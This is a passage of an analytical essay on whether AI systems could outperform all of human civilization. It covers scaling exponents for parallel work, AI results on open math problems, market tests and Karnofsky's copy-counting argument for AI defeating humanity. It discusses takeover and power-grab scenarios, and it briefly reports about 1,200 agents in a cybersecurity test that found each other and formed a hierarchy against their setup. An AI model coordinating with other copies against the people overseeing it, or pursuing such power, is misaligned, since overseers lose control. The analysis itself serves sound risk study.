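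Yudkowsky has the same difficulty. He thinks science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists, because the world did not change more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the later period had many more scientists. He accepts that harder problems could be part of the reason, but puts more weight on the failings of scientific institutions. He also says that a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand. Taken literally, that would put λ near zero, but people remember only the startups that succeeded.

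Yudkowsky's most vivid evidence is the chess match between Kasparov and the World, which he describes as one brain beating those of about five thousand voters on a typical move. He later added a footnote saying that Kasparov had apparently been reading the World team's online discussions during the game, while the team could not see Kasparov's analysis. He wrote that this "weakens the degree of evidence substantially", yet four years later he cited the match in arguing against Chollet without mentioning the problem. Chess is also close to a best-member task, so even a fair match would have provided little evidence about building an industry.

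Henrich and Muthukrishna, however, report that larger American cities produce more innovations per person, and that patenting per person doubled in the two decades after a railroad reached a county. If output per person rises with the number of people, the exponent for the group's total output is above 1, outside the range in the table. The pattern could arise because inventive people move to big cities, but immigration depended partly on accidents such as famines and railroad routes, and data on it suggest that newcomers also made existing residents more inventive.

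Inventors in a city can work on many unrelated projects and borrow from each other when it suits them, so they seldom have to wait for one another the way 100,000 workers building the same bomb do.

Studies of simpler technology are also mixed. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reviews this literature and reports that cultural complexity tends to grow with the logarithm of population. On that pattern, a population of a thousand would have to grow to a million for complexity to double. Music and language do not clearly evolve faster in larger populations.

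Having more people to learn from can even hurt. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* describes an experiment in which volunteers made paper planes after seeing earlier volunteers' designs. When each volunteer saw one design, the planes improved over the generations, about as much as when people practiced alone. When each saw two or four, the planes did not improve, perhaps because there was too much to remember. This conflicts with the knot-tying result, and the difference may depend on whether learners can tell which teacher is worth copying.

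A λ between 0.5 and 1 seems reasonable for a single large research project, but this is only a guess. The AI needed to match a hundred thousand people differs by a factor of about 316 between the two ends of that range. Anyone who relies on one value should check whether the conclusion still holds at another.

The exponent also depends on what else the workers need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research effort as a combination of labor and computing power, and applies λ to that combination. If computing power is the scarce input, adding researchers does little even when they never duplicate each other's work, and a better researcher may not get much more done.

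### Where the step holds

Beating every person is enough to beat civilization at a best-member task if people cannot divide the problem up or make up for lower ability with many different attempts. It is also enough when people have no time to coordinate. If a decision must be made in two seconds, for example, civilization does no better than the person making it.

An AI that beats every person can still beat civilization at theoretical research and at designing software or machines, but only if its lead is large enough to make up for the number of people working. A narrow lead over each person is enough only if λ is very low. The AI also needs the unwritten knowledge that the work depends on, which makes beating civilization harder in physical engineering than in programming.

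Beating every person does not amount to beating civilization in mining, manufacturing and other work that needs many workers, unless the AI also controls the machines that do the work. An AI a thousand times as good as any engineer can design a better factory and may need fewer workers to build it, but the concrete still takes the same time to set.

One way to judge a task is to ask whether ten times as many competent people would do it much better or faster. If they would hardly change the result, because only the best person's answer counts, an AI that beats that person has probably beaten everyone. If they would finish several times sooner, the AI has to beat their combined effort. Most plans for taking over a country would include both kinds of task, so an AI might find the decisive idea before anyone else and then need years, or a great many human helpers, to carry it out.

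## How to test an AI against civilization as a whole

Researchers can hire a team of engineers to compare with an AI, but they can't hire all of civilization. The best available substitute is to test the AI on a problem that has been open for decades, because every living expert has had the chance to solve it. Another test is whether human advice still improves the AI's results. If nobody's advice helps, people have nothing left to add at that task, however many of them work together.

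### Problems that nobody had solved

An AI that solves a long-open problem has done something civilization had not, but civilization might have been able to do it, since the people best placed to solve it may have been working on something else. Someone may even have solved it in secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the encryption method now called RSA in 1973, four years before three academics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did, but the public learned of his work only in 1997.

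AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart along a line gives n − 1 pairs, and cleverer arrangements give more. Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. It worked without step-by-step human guidance, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

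The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Since the 1930s mathematicians had wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth, and the question became one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) showed that the flow can break down, or "blow up". A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can form a vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time. In November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University showed that a flow can blow up without the outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they used AI heavily.

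About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model found OpenAI's proof in 88 hours, but the company's staff made several choices during the work. They told some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When the model solved a related problem about fluids without friction (the Euler equations), they moved computing power from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful partial results, which they passed between groups.

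The AI also had an unusually good starting point. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, with the underlying strategy. They added together infinitely many well-behaved layers to build a flow that blows up. Tao (2026) explained that each new layer consists of small, rapid ripples that the slower motion below amplifies. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could not keep the outside force smooth after adding all the layers, but the AI did.

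Credit for the step is disputed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, to show that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and then adopted their method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI admits that rumors prompted its effort but denies that its staff or its AI saw the pair's work before the pair released it. It says it's unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but it cannot rule this out. The proof is correct either way, but if the model learned part of the method from the pair, it went less far beyond existing knowledge than OpenAI's account suggests.

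The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its model Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea", which Claude's result seemed to provide. On November 20, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes steering the work toward a promising combination of two ideas, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. He published the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics it uses.

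In December an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which extend ordinary space to infinitely many dimensions while keeping lengths and angles, and rules that move the points of such a space without stretching it too much. The question was whether every such rule has a smaller region, other than the zero point, that it never moves anything out of. (The region has to be a closed subspace, the equivalent of a line or plane through zero.) The model built a rule that has no such region. The mathematician Per Enflo, who had found an early counterexample in a broader class of spaces, had argued in 2023 that every such rule on a Hilbert space has one. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic's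 researchers read and confirmed the model's argument and improved its presentation. The auditors ran the argument through three proof checkers and confirmed that the computer-checked proof covers Hilbert spaces, not just the broader class.

Cryptography is a test where people had stronger reasons to look. Criminals would pay a great deal for mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, and governments employ mathematicians to look for them. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had separately found such weaknesses in some of this cryptography. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new, although an intelligence service that already knew might not have said so.

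### Cheap checking

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how people could certify the proof within a day even though nobody had read it in full.

1. Experts had already made sure that the formal statement of the hypothesis, in Lean's shared library, was the right one.
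2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly the statement in the library.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own checks found no errors either. He also confirmed a rewritten proof of only about 76,000 lines.

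Checking like this makes many attempts worthwhile. Suppose an AI has one chance in 1,000 of finding a correct proof each time it tries. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, and the checker can identify it. Without a checker, someone would have to choose among 3,000 plausible arguments, nearly all of them wrong. Writing machine-checkable proofs was extremely tedious until very recently, according to *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026). AI now does much of that work too, and it needed only 17 more hours to write the Navier–Stokes proof in that form.

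A counterexample can be even easier to check. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find one to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomials. Anyone with algebra software can confirm that it works. By contrast, a minister who adopts a bad industrial policy may not find out for ten years, and can't try 3,000 policies and keep the best.

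### When human advice stops helping

An AI is efficient when human advice no longer helps it, which is a higher standard than always winning. By 2005 the best chess programs could beat almost anyone. But in "freestyle" or "centaur" chess, where people and programs choose moves together, a person could still improve on the program's play by noticing when it misjudged a position. Arbital suggests that these pairs began losing to programs alone around 2016, though there is little evidence for the date beyond the fact that people had stopped talking about centaur chess.

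Let S(AI) be the AI's average score alone, and S(AI + g) its score when a group of people g can advise or overrule it. The AI is efficient relative to humanity if S(AI + g) is no higher than S(AI) for any group g. One group that reliably raises the score shows that the AI is not efficient. Nobody can test every group, but a standing prize for anyone who improves on the AI would be a reasonable approximation. The group must have real control over the result, because an AI that ignored everyone would pass automatically.

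*After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Deep Blue won in 1997, so if Arbital's date is right, people could still help chess programs for almost twenty years after that. Research mathematics may move through the same stage much faster, but it does not seem to have finished it as of late 2026. Alpöge steered Claude toward the right setting, and OpenAI's staff decided which results to pass on. Nobody repeated either project without the people, so their contribution is hard to measure. The invariant subspace result looks closest to efficiency, since the researchers' reported role was to confirm and polish an argument the model had already found.

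### Market prices

Market prices make a good test because they combine what many people know. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if some event happens. If it costs 30 cents, traders who think the chance is above 30% will buy and those who think it is lower will sell, until the price roughly reflects what they collectively know. An AI with better estimates than the market could make money by trading.

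Telling skill from luck would take many trades. If the true chance of an event is 40%, a contract bought at 30 cents earns 10 cents on average, but each one either gains 70 cents or loses 30. The AI would need about 96 independent contracts before its average gain was two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. With an advantage of only one cent per contract, it would need about 8,600, so a few good weeks of trading are weak evidence of skill.

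Computers have beaten market prices in narrow ways for decades. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the Medallion fund, which trades by algorithm, returned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. But the fund depends on an expert team of scientists, and it limits its size because larger trades would push prices against it. It found small errors in some prices, which is a much smaller achievement than knowing more than the market in general.

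There is little public evidence on whether the newest AI models beat market prices, and forecasters of every kind did badly on the Riemann proof. Superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate records, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Prediction markets also gave Riemann low odds. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window in an example reproduced by Mowshowitz. One of its mistakes was not to consider that somebody might be asking because the proof already existed. This is a single event, and a few people at Anthropic knew something that no trader did, but an AI that beats the market ought to differ from it in the right direction.

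Prediction markets may be easier to beat than large financial ones. Within about a week of the proof, the market price of a bet that P versus NP, another famous problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks this was an overreaction. If so, a calmer forecaster, human or AI, could have profited.

As traders adopt AI, prices come to reflect the AI systems' forecasts. An AI that still beat the market would be outperforming a civilization that uses all its tools, including other AI. Public evidence of such an AI may appear late, because its owner would have good reason to keep it secret.

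### How strong the evidence is

A list of open problems contains only problems that people have failed to solve, so an AI that solves some of them may look stronger than it would on a fair sample of what civilization can do. Companies also choose which results to announce. In September, OpenAI tried its model on all six remaining Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, though it moved most of its computing power to that problem partway through.

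Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, accepts that AI's earlier wins might have come on problems that happened to suit it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis is different because people had for decades named it as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. This is a good answer to the charge of picking easy cases within mathematics, but it is less informative about problems in other fields.

Some of the problems had also received very little attention. The Brief (2026) summarizes a paper in which an AI system solved nine of Erdős's open problems and 44 conjectures about number sequences, for hundreds of dollars each. Some of these may have stayed open mainly because no expert had spent a month on them. Even for Navier–Stokes, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were outsiders who worked with pen and paper while most of the field relied on computer simulation. Very few of the thousands of people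 who understood the problem were following the approach that worked.

The Riemann hypothesis had received far more attention, and people may have been getting close to a proof too. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had been sharing a draft proof of more than 900 pages with other mathematicians for months. Masullo says it is far from ready, and it may fail. If it succeeds, the AI will have been ahead of civilization by a few years at most.

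The AI also drew on published human mathematics. Rubinstein has catalogued the published results behind the Riemann proof, and Alpöge describes its central argument as a descendant of one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov. But every mathematician had access to the same work, so the proof still counts as a win for the AI.

Proving a theorem is largely a best-member task, so an AI could contribute to these results without outperforming all mathematicians combined. The mathematicians who used Claude were also part of civilization, and Claude was one of their tools.

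### Whether new ideas are the scarce input

One argument for taking these narrow wins very seriously is that civilization has plenty of workers and factories but few important new ideas. An idea costs almost nothing to copy, and it can take effect at once if the equipment to use it already exists. Yudkowsky thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of partly enriched uranium.

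The mathematical results themselves gave their owners little direct power. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so anyone who needed it could already work as if it were. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) wrote that settling the Navier–Stokes question would not radically change weather or climate modeling, because people already know what those models can and can't do.

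The cryptographic weaknesses fit the argument better. Finding one is close to a best-member task, but repairing the damage is a pooled-effort task, because engineers at thousands of organizations have to replace software in browsers, banks and phones. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch to newer standards to the first half of 2027, which is still months away. Someone who found such a weakness and kept it secret could have an advantage for at least that long.

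It is less clear whether the ability extends to other work. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's prediction is most convincing for jobs such as making training code run faster, where a computer can measure the result within hours. It is less convincing for deciding which experiments are worth doing, since METR's researchers judged none of the AI-designed tests in their November update useful. In software, new ideas are probably the scarce input, and an AI that supplies them could gain a lot of power quickly.

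### Supply chains and chip factories

Building a chip industry from nothing might be the industrial equivalent of proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each has more than 100,000 parts. A chip factory also needs many other machines, very pure chemicals, steady power and thousands of trained staff. Running a large supply chain is a pooled-effort task too, since somebody has to find another supplier when a port closes and persuade that supplier to put their order first. As of December 2026, no AI had done either by itself.

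The nearest result comes from mathematics. Fermat's last theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles completed a proof in the 1990s. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project, planned to take several years, for many volunteers to translate a proof into Lean. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, finished a translation in 11 days. It wrote 13 million lines and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems.

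The line count exaggerates the useful work, since the rewritten Riemann proof is less than 1/200 as long as the original. But Claude still beat an organized group at a job that people had divided among themselves because it was too large for one person. So pooled effort is not a reliable human advantage when the work is all thinking and a computer can check each piece.

A chip factory lacks both features. Its parts depend on each other, and an engineer may learn only weeks later that a small change in one step has ruined the chips. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect much of the thinking that today's AI can do to become cheap and widely available, and whatever thinking still needs humans to become the economy's bottleneck. Physical work that still needs human hands should become a bottleneck too. A direct test would give an AI and an experienced manufacturer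 the same budget to set up a small factory, let each hire whomever it could persuade, and record how long each took to ship its first thousand working products.

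## How to count copies, speed and coordination

An AI company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips for. Many copies of an AI no better than a competent person might therefore match a large organization, or even a civilization. Whether they could depends on how many copies there are, how fast each one works and how much effort they waste when they work together.

### Karnofsky's calculation

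Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, made the best-known argument of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He uses "defeat" to mean killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He thinks an AI far more capable than any person could do this, but that less capable AIs could too. His argument assumes only that each AI can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, so it depends on how many copies there would be.

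He takes his numbers from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing power such an AI would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single step of arithmetic.

1. Training the first human-level AI takes about 10^30 FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes about 10^14 FLOP per second.
3. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, which is about 300 million years.
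4. Instead of one copy for 300 million years, the developer could run 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky puts the number of copies at 5–10% of the world's working-age population of about 5 billion. They would outnumber the staff of Intel or Google by more than 1,000 to one, and the American armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one. He expects their numbers to keep growing, because the copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on less computing power. He compares them to a vast population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization using only the internet.

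In one way the percentage is too low, because copies can work longer hours than people. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. If 300 million copies ran day and night, they would work about as many hours as 1.3 billion full-time employees.

The 300 million figure also depends on two guesses, how much computing power it takes to train such an AI and how much it takes to run each copy. Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. With her figure, the computing power used for training would run only 30 million copies. He notes that using her central estimates throughout would raise the count, because training would also take more computing power, but such an AI would then arrive later.

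### What a copy costs to run

The calculation works only if training a model costs far more than running it. That may not hold for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting. If 300 million copies each did one such task a day, it would cost $900 billion a day, nearly three times the daily output of the world economy.

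Part of the cost of running a model in an expensive setting may already pay for many copies, because the model can attempt the same problem many times and pick the most common answer. If we treat the result as the work of one very able AI, counting those attempts as extra workers would count them twice.

The price of a given level of ability is also falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, because hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 and algorithms by about 3. Market prices have fallen faster, about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. After two years, o3's $3,000 task would cost about $190 at the slower rate and $18 at the faster one.

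OpenAI's more recent work on the Navier–Stokes problem cost "millions of dollars", according to company executives cited in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the roughly 10,000 agents all ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours at between $2 and $10 an hour. If some ran for less time, each hour cost more. At $2 to $10 an hour, running Karnofsky's 300 million copies for a year would cost between $5 trillion and $26 trillion. No company could pay that in 2026, but it no longer exceeds the world's annual output.

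The best models, however, keep getting more expensive to run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. The first AI that can do any remote job will probably be one of these leading models, and its developer might be able to afford only thousands of copies at first. The same money would buy a thousand times as many copies after a little under three years if prices fall by a factor of 13 a year, or after five years if they fall by a factor of four.

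So cost would delay Karnofsky's scenario more than prevent it. The delay matters because other companies and governments would also be buying copies during those years. Genewein and colleagues add that cheap older models may not be good enough in a contest such as cyber-defense, where each side needs the best model available. If so, falling prices would help less with a power grab than with ordinary office work.

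### How many copies the chips could run

Epoch AI estimated the possible number of AI workers in October 2026 from the supply of the specialized memory that AI chips need. Memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 would be enough for chips that could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on the leading models, where an agent is one session of a model running without a break. In working hours, Li and Bye (2026) equate this to 140 million to 700 million full-time employees in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, with the working hours of 8 billion employees.

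Karnofsky's 300 million copies are two to nine times the estimate for leading models, which is fairly close for a 2022 calculation about 2036. But his figure was for one developer, while Epoch's estimate covers nearly all the AI chips the world will make in three years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A developer that had a tenth of the chips and used them all to run agents would have 3 million to 17 million copies.

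That could change quickly. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. But chips take time to install and electricity costs money, and Li and Bye say demand may not keep up with the supply of agents.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as one worker. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI already had enough chips to run tens of millions of digital workers on the narrow set of tasks that its models could do. The same calculation gives only about 100,000, some 500 times fewer, if one assumes that each worker needs as much computing power as a human brain. The larger number applies to work that AI can already do, while the smaller one is a guess about what it would take to replace a whole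 person, which is closer to what Karnofsky had in mind.

### From copies to an amount of work

If a company can run 10 million copies of an AI, the size of the human organization they match also depends on how much effort they waste when working in parallel. The parallel exponent λ accounts for this waste in both people and AI copies, with n workers achieving as much as n^λ workers who waste no effort.

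Let a be the amount of work one copy does at human speed, measured in average workers, and let s be how many times faster than a person it runs. N copies match n people when

a·s·N^λ = n^λ, or equivalently N = n / (a·s)^(1/λ).

The table gives the number of copies needed to match 100,000 people, Grace's figure for the Manhattan Project.

| Value of a·s | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
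| 0.1 | 1 million | 2.2 million | 10 million | 1 billion |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,642 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 215 | 10 | 1 |

If each copy does the work of ten people, matching 100,000 people takes 10,000 copies when the exponent λ is 1, but only 1,000 when λ is 0.5. The lower exponent reduces the number of copies needed because the 100,000 people waste most of their effort, and the smaller team of copies wastes less.

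The first row shows the opposite. If each copy is worth a tenth of a worker, perhaps because it makes so many mistakes, a low exponent means that many more copies are needed to make up for it. Ten million weak copies would also get in each other's way. At a task the AI can't do at all, a is zero and no number of copies is enough. This limits what we can learn from counting AI workers in late 2026, when models that prove famous theorems still fall short of the standard Epoch sets for its own staff.

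The formula also assumes that copies and people lose effort to coordination at the same rate. If the copies have their own exponent, μ, the condition becomes a·s·N^μ = n^λ. Suppose λ is 0.75 for the people and each copy is worth ten of them. If μ is also 0.75, it takes 4,642 copies to match the 100,000 people. About 1,100 are enough if the copies cooperate better, with μ at 0.9, but it takes more than 300,000 if they cooperate worse, with μ at 0.5. So how well copies work together can matter more than whether a company has a million of them or ten million.

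### Why speed escapes the losses

The exponent applies to N but not to s, so doubling s always doubles the output, while doubling N raises it by 68% if the exponent is 0.75 and by 41% if it is 0.5. A team that runs twice as fast has no new members who need briefing or might repeat somebody else's experiment, and its members read and answer each other's messages twice as fast.

Speed also helps with work that has to happen in order. Suppose a proof needs ten ideas, each building on the one before and taking a mathematician about a month. Ten thousand copies working at human speed might find some of the ideas sooner, but they can't start on the tenth until they have the ninth. A single copy at ten times human speed would finish in about a month.

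Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, illustrates the point with a factory that builds robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Trammell thinks the usual rule, N^λ, overstates what large numbers of copies can do, because output under that rule keeps growing as copies are added. He argues that a project can use only a limited number of researchers at any given time, and that raising this limit takes new methods for dividing the work and combining the results.

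A developer can often choose between running more copies of an AI and running faster ones. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written of millions of copies that work 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

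If a is 1, which leaves out any advantage in quality, and the exponent is 0.5, the million copies in AI 2027, running at 50 times human speed, would do as much as 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000 people who waste nothing. If the company used the same chips to run 50 million copies at human speed, they would do as much as only about 7,100 such people. The real gap would be smaller, because running a model faster usually takes more computing power per word.

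The formula implies that 50,000 people who waste no effort can do as much as 2.5 billion ordinary people working on one project. The second number is so large mainly because the formula has those 2.5 billion people wasting almost all their effort, rather than because the AI is so capable. That is a good reason not to trust the formula for projects of that size.

Thinking faster does not shorten the time spent waiting for the rest of the world. If a ten-month project consists of five months of thinking and five months of waiting for experiments, an AI that thinks ten times as fast will finish it in five and a half months, and one that thinks a million times as fast will still need five. For most laboratory work, s is therefore much smaller than the speed at which a model produces text.

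### Two million agents on a social network

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs all over the world coordinate against humans. He thinks that if they do, it won't help that many rival companies and governments have AI, because what matters is how the AIs' total number and resources compare with those of humans. Without that assumption, some of the copies would be working for the people resisting and would count on the human side.

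Copies may not cooperate even when their goals don't conflict. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, looked for collective intelligence on MoltBook, a social network of more than two million AI agents. They counted a group as collectively intelligent only if it did better than its best member could alone. They posted problems from accounts that looked like any other agent's and observed how the other agents responded.

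The hardest problems were 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test designed to be too difficult for current models. Two of the models that many MoltBook agents run on got 7.0% and 15.7% of the questions right when working alone. On MoltBook, 98.4% of the questions received no comments, and the discussions reached the right answer for 0.14% of all the questions. Agents commented on 35 questions, and about three-quarters of their comments were superficial or irrelevant. The discussions got 8.6% of those 35 questions right, which is between the two models' scores on the full set.

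On easier tasks, the agents failed mostly because they didn't reply. Li and colleagues posted 103 grade-school arithmetic problems and scattered the necessary facts across comments by different accounts. No agent replied to 93 of them. But of the 12 replies that tried to solve a problem, 11 were right, so the agents could combine other agents' information when they tried. In the simplest task, an agent only had to read the last number in a thread and post the next one. No agent replied in 35 of the 50 threads, and only 6 of the 17 replies in the rest continued the count correctly.

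This is good evidence that two million agents in one place are not a team of two million, but poor evidence about what a developer could do with them. The agents had no shared goal and no reason to answer, and a person who posted a hard exam question on an ordinary social network might not get much help either. Li and colleagues say they tested spontaneous cooperation, not designed teams.

Agents that share a task can behave very differently. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test but found each other and formed a hierarchy.

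### Ten thousand agents with a plan

From the start, OpenAI divided the agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem into groups of various sizes, and agents could send messages only within their own group. Staff encouraged the groups to try a variety of approaches. OpenAI reports that the agents exchanged 2.7 million messages on the problem and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write.

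For 10,000 agents, that comes to about 270 messages each, or three an hour. A team that size contains nearly 50 million pairs, so there was about one message for every 18 pairs. The agents did not need everyone to talk to everyone, which is the burden Brooks warned about in large programming projects.

We can't infer the exponent from this result, because nobody ran the same problem with 1,000 agents or with one. A computer could check each proposed proof, so having many agents would have helped somewhat even if they had never communicated. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents settled the related question about the Euler equations in about 50 hours, but that was a different problem, and OpenAI then gave its solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger populations of agents the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time, to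 see when the extra agents start duplicating work.

Companies that run large teams of agents have had to find a workable structure by trial and error. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the maker of the programming tool Cursor describes adding an agent to check quality and settle conflicts between the others. The agent caused more delays than it prevented. Agents duplicated each other's work and drifted off the task when there was too little structure, but too much made the system fragile.

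### When a team beats one agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams. They tested 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and token budget. The fixed budget matters because a team that uses ten times as many tokens as one agent ought to do better even if its members never help each other.

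A team with a coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which splits into separate questions. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by between 39% and 70%, so the exponent in the formula was below zero. Messages used tokens that a single agent could have used for thinking, and the plan became less coherent as it passed between agents.

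Teams of agents brought little benefit, and sometimes did harm, once a single agent could manage about 45% of a task. Mistakes spread much more when agents didn't check each other's work than when a coordinator reviewed the results.

The teams were small and the models date from 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date. The contrast between divisible and sequential work is likely to last, since it also holds for people. It suggests that no single value of μ can describe an AI "population". A plan to seize power might include both kinds of work. Extra copies would help enormously with searching a million computers for a weakness, but a committee of a million copies could be worse than one copy at deciding what to do on the day.

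Copies have some advantages that no human team has. Trammell points out that a new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, including the state of the project, whereas a new employee may need months of training. Copies can share code and experiment logs directly, and they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. When AI takes over research, he expects a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work at once, followed by a new ceiling.

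### Shared blind spots

The similarity between copies of a model makes them easy to coordinate, but it also makes them poor critics of each other. If one copy overlooks a flaw in a plan, another is likely to overlook it too. Trammell thinks quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred copies of Einstein than with just Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed with each other. He argues this without measuring how similar the copies' errors are.

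For estimates and forecasts, the earlier example of storm predictions shows how much this could matter. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' errors, the average of N copies is only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With ρ at 0.1, ten thousand copies are worth about ten. With ρ at 0.5 they are worth two, and another million copies would change nothing.

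A shared blind spot limits the chance that copies of a model will find a solution. Suppose there is a 30% chance that no copy can find the key idea, and that otherwise each copy finds it with probability p. The chance that at least one of N copies succeeds is 0.7 × (1 − (1 − p)^N), which never rises above 70%. METR's results for GPT-5 looked somewhat like this. The model failed some tasks on every run, and extra copies would probably not have helped with those.

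Counting copies is more reliable when the copies do different tasks. If 1,000 copies each translate a different file of a program, their similar reasoning matters little as long as something other than another copy checks the result, as Bun's test suite did for Sumner.

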